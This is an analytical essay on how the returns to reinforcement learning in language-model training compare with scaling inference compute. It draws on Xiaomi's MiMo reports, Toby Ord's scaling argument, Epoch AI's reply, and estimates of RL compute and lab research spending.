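The previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 19.0 on DeepSWE. V2.6-Pro had already reached 58.4 when RL began, so 39.4 points of the improvement came before the run and 14.2 during it. Xiaomi credits the earlier stages with preparing the model to explore agentic tasks. Some of the training data for those stages may have come from models that had been through RL, but comparing only the two released models would still greatly overstate the gain from this RL run.

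It is similarly unclear which stage of training produced the final scores. *MiMo-V2.6* lists 71.9 for Pro and 67.9 for Flash as results after distillation, but Dong and colleagues give the same two numbers as results of mixed-task RL. If the first account is right, distillation raised Flash's score by 2.2 points and lowered Pro's by 0.7. The difference is small, but it can be hard to credit a published score to one stage of training even when the developer discloses a lot.

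We can't infer from these reports what closed laboratories do. In Xiaomi's comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 74.0 on DeepSWE and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0, close to Pro's 71.9, but models can reach similar scores with different amounts of pre-training, different verifiers and different rollout lengths. Closed laboratories also have their own chips, prices and stocks of environments, any of which could change the best way to divide a budget.

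Open weights don't make a run reproducible either. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot's public material on an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, explains how the company trained a model to direct up to 100 other agents, but not in enough detail to repeat the training. Xiaomi's run would be hard to repeat exactly because its engineers adjusted the clipping limits during training based on how varied the policy's output was.

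Some developers release much more. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models published with their training data, logs, RL code and intermediate checkpoints. Xiaomi released a nine-billion-parameter model, its RL software and about 7,000 tasks. RL on these tasks raised the small model's scores on all 11 benchmarks that Xiaomi tested, including from 37.1% to 52.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Other researchers could use this model and these tasks to run the comparisons missing from the large run, such as training with half as many kinds of task or using the grading budget for larger groups instead.

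## Estimates drawn from public benchmark results

The leading American laboratories publish much less about their training than Xiaomi and DeepSeek do, so outsiders try to estimate the returns to RL from benchmark charts, token prices and company accounts.

Many of the charts plot a benchmark score against compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor. If the points lie near a straight line, its slope shows how many percentage points a tenfold increase in compute adds. Comparing the slopes for RL compute and test-time inference compute gives a rough estimate of how large an increase in one matches a given increase in the other.

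Prices show what a customer pays to reach a given score, but they include the seller's profit. When DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which had similar scores. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* suggests that OpenAI's margins explain most of the gap.

### Ord's comparison of training and inference

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written at Oxford in November 2025, compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show accuracy on AIME over a 100-fold range of compute. The argument has four steps:

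1. With 100 times more inference, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase.
2. With 100 times more RL compute, it rises from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points per tenfold increase.
3. The slope for RL is about half the slope for inference, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases.
4. Going from 20% to 80% through RL would therefore take four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more compute.

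The result is sensitive to small errors in reading the scores. Taken literally, the scores in the first two steps give about 4,300 times, because 33 points is slightly more than half of 60.

A chart from the launch of o3 shows a similar slope. On another version of AIME, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, with o1 covering the first three tenfold increases and o3 the last. But o3 may have had better training tasks or a better starting model, in which case compute alone accounts for less of the gain than the chart suggests.

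Ord also compares how many tokens each model needs to reach the same score. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 needs about a third as many tokens. This fits the exchange rate, which equates a tenfold increase in RL compute with a roughly 3.2-fold increase in tokens. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but Ord has no separate figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so this comparison can't test the estimate.

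#### Where one model's gain came from

To see what a first round of RL contributes, Ord compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier model it was probably built from. With outputs as long as the earlier model's, the RL-trained model scored only slightly higher. Most of its improvement came from making good use of about 30 times as many tokens. At 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, a 30-fold increase corresponds to about 44 points.

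This larger part still depends on RL. The earlier model might have gained little from writing 30 times as much, so the split is better evidence of when a developer pays for the improvement than of what caused it.

#### Why RL was cheap at first

A developer pays for training once but for inference with every answer. Ord gives an example in which RL costs 1% as much as pre-training for o1 and 10% as much for o3. This tenfold increase in RL raises the total training cost by about 9%, while getting the same gain from longer answers would triple the cost of every answer.

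Scaling up RL adds little to total training compute only while RL uses much less compute than pre-training. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that Grok 4 had already reached this point. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far off, and that after another 10-fold or 100-fold increase, RL would stop yielding progress for little added compute.

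Moving from one numbered GPT model to the next used to take about 100 times more pre-training compute. Ord cites two studies suggesting that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, RL compute would have to grow a millionfold. This figure combines several rough estimates. If RL needed only 1.5 times as many increases, its compute would have to grow by a factor of about 32,000.

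#### A possible reason for the shallow slope

Ord links the poor returns to how few bits a reward conveys. But if RL were less efficient by a constant factor, the line on the chart would move to the right without becoming flatter.

The curve of score against training compute could be flatter if rollouts lengthen during training, as R1-Zero's answers steadily did. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times as many steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps would then have half the slope, plotted against the logarithm of compute, that it would have if length stayed constant. OpenAI hasn't published the lengths needed to check this for o1. If this explanation is right, preventing unnecessary growth in length would improve the returns to RL.

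### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI accepted much of the argument in a February 2026 reply. It agrees that when a model can solve a task by using more inference, adding inference often takes less compute than adding RL. It also agrees that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs, and that harder tasks often need more steps anyway. It thinks Ord may understate the returns to inference, because the charts mostly leave out methods such as choosing the best of several answers.

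Epoch AI's first objection is that the 10,000-fold figure relies on a few points from a chart with no numbers on its compute axis. The missing numbers are the lesser problem because Ord found another version of the chart that labels the relative scale, and ratios are enough to calculate a slope on a logarithmic axis. The shortage of data is harder to fix because, as far as Ord knows, OpenAI has published RL curves only for AIME.

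The second objection is that RL methods have improved. Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of ordinary GRPO in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. If OpenAI had doubled its slope since o1, the gap Ord found between RL and inference would disappear. But those experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, and outsiders don't know how efficient OpenAI's original method was. Epoch AI thinks the method probably left room for improvement, because RL was then such a small part of the budget that OpenAI had little reason to make it more efficient.

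Epoch AI also expects better and more varied tasks to have raised the returns. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) argues in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements would mostly continue the existing trend rather than speed up progress. By his estimate, even a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress.

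#### Falling costs at a fixed level of ability

Ord argues that longer reasoning creates a lasting cost. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score.

That is 8.6 times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. A threefold fall in eight months equals about 5.2-fold in a year, which is at the low end of Epoch AI's general estimate of 5 to 10 times per year. At those rates, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years.

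Epoch AI cautions that much of the saving comes from small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, which tend to do especially well on benchmarks and be less reliable elsewhere. It adds that there may be a minimum size below which a model can't do general agentic work.

When a given level of model ability gets cheaper, the costs of RL don't all fall equally. A developer training its most capable model has to generate rollouts with that model, so it can't switch to a cheaper one. The models that verify outputs and build environments only need to be good enough for those tasks, so the developer can replace them whenever a smaller model reaches that standard. Faster chips and better inference software reduce the cost of all three. If a price fell because a seller accepted a smaller margin, a laboratory that runs its own models saves nothing.

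### Testing both sides against later results

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) varied the inference budget on seven difficult benchmarks. Budgets above those that developers typically report brought substantial further gains on FrontierMath, on the broad exam HLE and on cybersecurity tasks, but much smaller gains on health questions and on two software engineering benchmarks. Ord's rise from 20% to 80% is therefore not a general rule, and Ord acknowledges that some combinations of model and benchmark level off earlier.

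DeepSeek's V4-Pro provides another rough check of Ord's slope. If its Max mode used three times as many tokens as its High mode, in line with their context limits, the slope would predict a gain of about 14 points. The gain was 10.9 points on Apex but only 1.2 on the competition where High was already close to the maximum. The modes were also trained differently, but the results still show that the slope flattens near the top of a benchmark.

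*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that newer models did better than older ones at larger budgets mainly because they could solve more tasks and solved them more reliably. They didn't consistently use fewer tokens, so Epoch AI's FrontierMath example may not be typical. Costs can still fall if each token becomes cheaper.

The same result suggests that Ord's exchange rate misses some of what training achieves. If ten times more RL were always equivalent to three times more inference, the older model could always catch up by generating more tokens. But a newer model can solve some tasks that the older one fails even with a large inference budget. This fits Epoch AI's point that RL can make it possible to solve tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before. New generations also differ in their pre-training, however, so the improvement can't all be attributed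 to RL.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) collected historical prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year, but that much of the progress in top scores required more expensive models. Buyers can therefore get last year's ability for far less, though those who always want the best model may not save anything. Developers running RL on their newest model are closer to the latter group.

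Xiaomi's run also fits part of Ord's account, because its model used more tokens on the benchmark as its score rose, which raised the cost per task.

The forecast of slower progress is harder to assess. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of ability began rising faster around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. It warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. But Ord never denied that the first increases in RL produced large gains. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he says he expects appreciable slowing in 2027 and later, not in 2026, so continued progress in 2026 doesn't count against his forecast.

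### How much reinforcement learning laboratories run

How soon RL takes up a large part of total training compute depends on its current share. Four months after releasing o1, OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that this figure almost certainly covers RL alone. The earliest version of o1 on OpenAI's chart scored about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and such a score would be very unlikely if the compute included pre-training.

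The chart doesn't give absolute amounts, so Epoch AI looked to other models. The table collects estimates from several sources.

| Model | RL compute | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, early estimate | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, disclosed | 101,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |
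| Grok 4 | not disclosed | about equal, from xAI's chart |

A good benchmark score doesn't measure how much RL a model had, because a model can gain some of the benefit of another developer's RL by training on the outputs of that developer's model. Llama-Nemotron Ultra performed about as well as R1 and o1 with a much smaller share of RL, but Nvidia had first trained it on reasoning written by R1. Microsoft likewise trained Phi-4-reasoning on outputs from o3-mini.

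#### Two figures for R1

The two figures for DeepSeek differ by a factor of five and measure different things. The first is an estimate of arithmetic, which Epoch AI made before DeepSeek disclosed its batch size. It assumed 8,000 steps, 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

Epoch AI's estimate comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, at 8 FLOP per token for each of 37 billion active parameters, compared with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training. Epoch AI took the number of questions and answers from DeepSeek's earlier work and called this assumption the biggest uncertainty in the calculation.

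The second figure is a share of GPU time. *DeepSeek-R1* later reported 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues divide by the pre-training time to get 3.75%. That figure leaves out the rest of R1's development, which took 5,000 GPU-hours to create examples for supervised training and 41,000 to train R1 itself. Including these raises the share to about 5.5%.

The early estimate was also far too high, so the difference in coverage doesn't explain the gap. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, while Epoch AI's assumptions imply 524 million. The reported GPU time also rules out the estimate. At the peak speed Epoch AI gives for these chips, 101,000 GPU-hours could supply at most about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and no training run comes close to peak speed.

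Given the disclosed batch size and Epoch AI's average of 4,000 tokens per answer, R1-Zero's RL would have needed only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of pre-training's arithmetic. Longer answers would raise that somewhat. RL therefore took a much larger share of the chips' time than of the arithmetic, as expected when generation leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. A developer who compares RL with pre-training by FLOP alone could greatly underestimate the chip time RL needs.

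#### How quickly RL could catch up

Epoch AI also cites a January 2025 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL. He said that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were moving quickly towards spending hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

Epoch AI calculated that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would probably catch up with total training compute by 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. This forecast started from the early estimate for R1. If the starting point were 100 times lower, RL compute would need two more tenfold increases to catch up, which would take another six to ten months at the same pace. But o1 and o3 may have used far more RL compute than R1, so the correction for R1 doesn't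 necessarily delay the date for OpenAI.

### How companies divide their research compute

Final training runs account for only part of a laboratory's research spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research compute with the estimated cost of training their released models.

| Company | Research compute | Share for final runs |
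|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The estimates have wide margins of error. Excluding one family of models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, for example, though Denain and Wu consider that figure a lower bound. The shares also measure spending rather than arithmetic. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

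Ord claims that leading developers already spend more on deploying models than on training them. For Anthropic, this depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so the claim would be wrong if training includes all research compute. If final training runs took a tenth of that compute, as at OpenAI, they cost about $0.4 billion, and the claim would be right for those runs alone.

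Company accounts use "inference" to mean serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, but the research half includes the rollouts, grading and data generation in RL, which also involve running models. The accounts therefore can't show how much of a laboratory's compute goes to running models.

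Denain and Wu don't settle this either. Their final runs include both pre-training and post-training, so the rollouts and grading for a released model fall within the smaller share. The larger share covers experiments, unreleased models, basic research and synthetic data, without separate figures. The accounts don't show how much of its research compute OpenAI spent on synthetic data, but a tenth would have been $500 million, about as much as all its final runs.

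Greenblatt estimates that training on a hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, for 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, and suggests that spending a similar amount on creating the task could be reasonable. At Xiaomi's later cost of over $3 per rollout, including grading and updates, the range would be roughly $300 to $3,000. He still expects companies to spend about ten times less on environments than on RL compute, because buying more chips is much easier than producing more good tasks. His figure also includes human labour, so the share for model-written environments would be smaller still.
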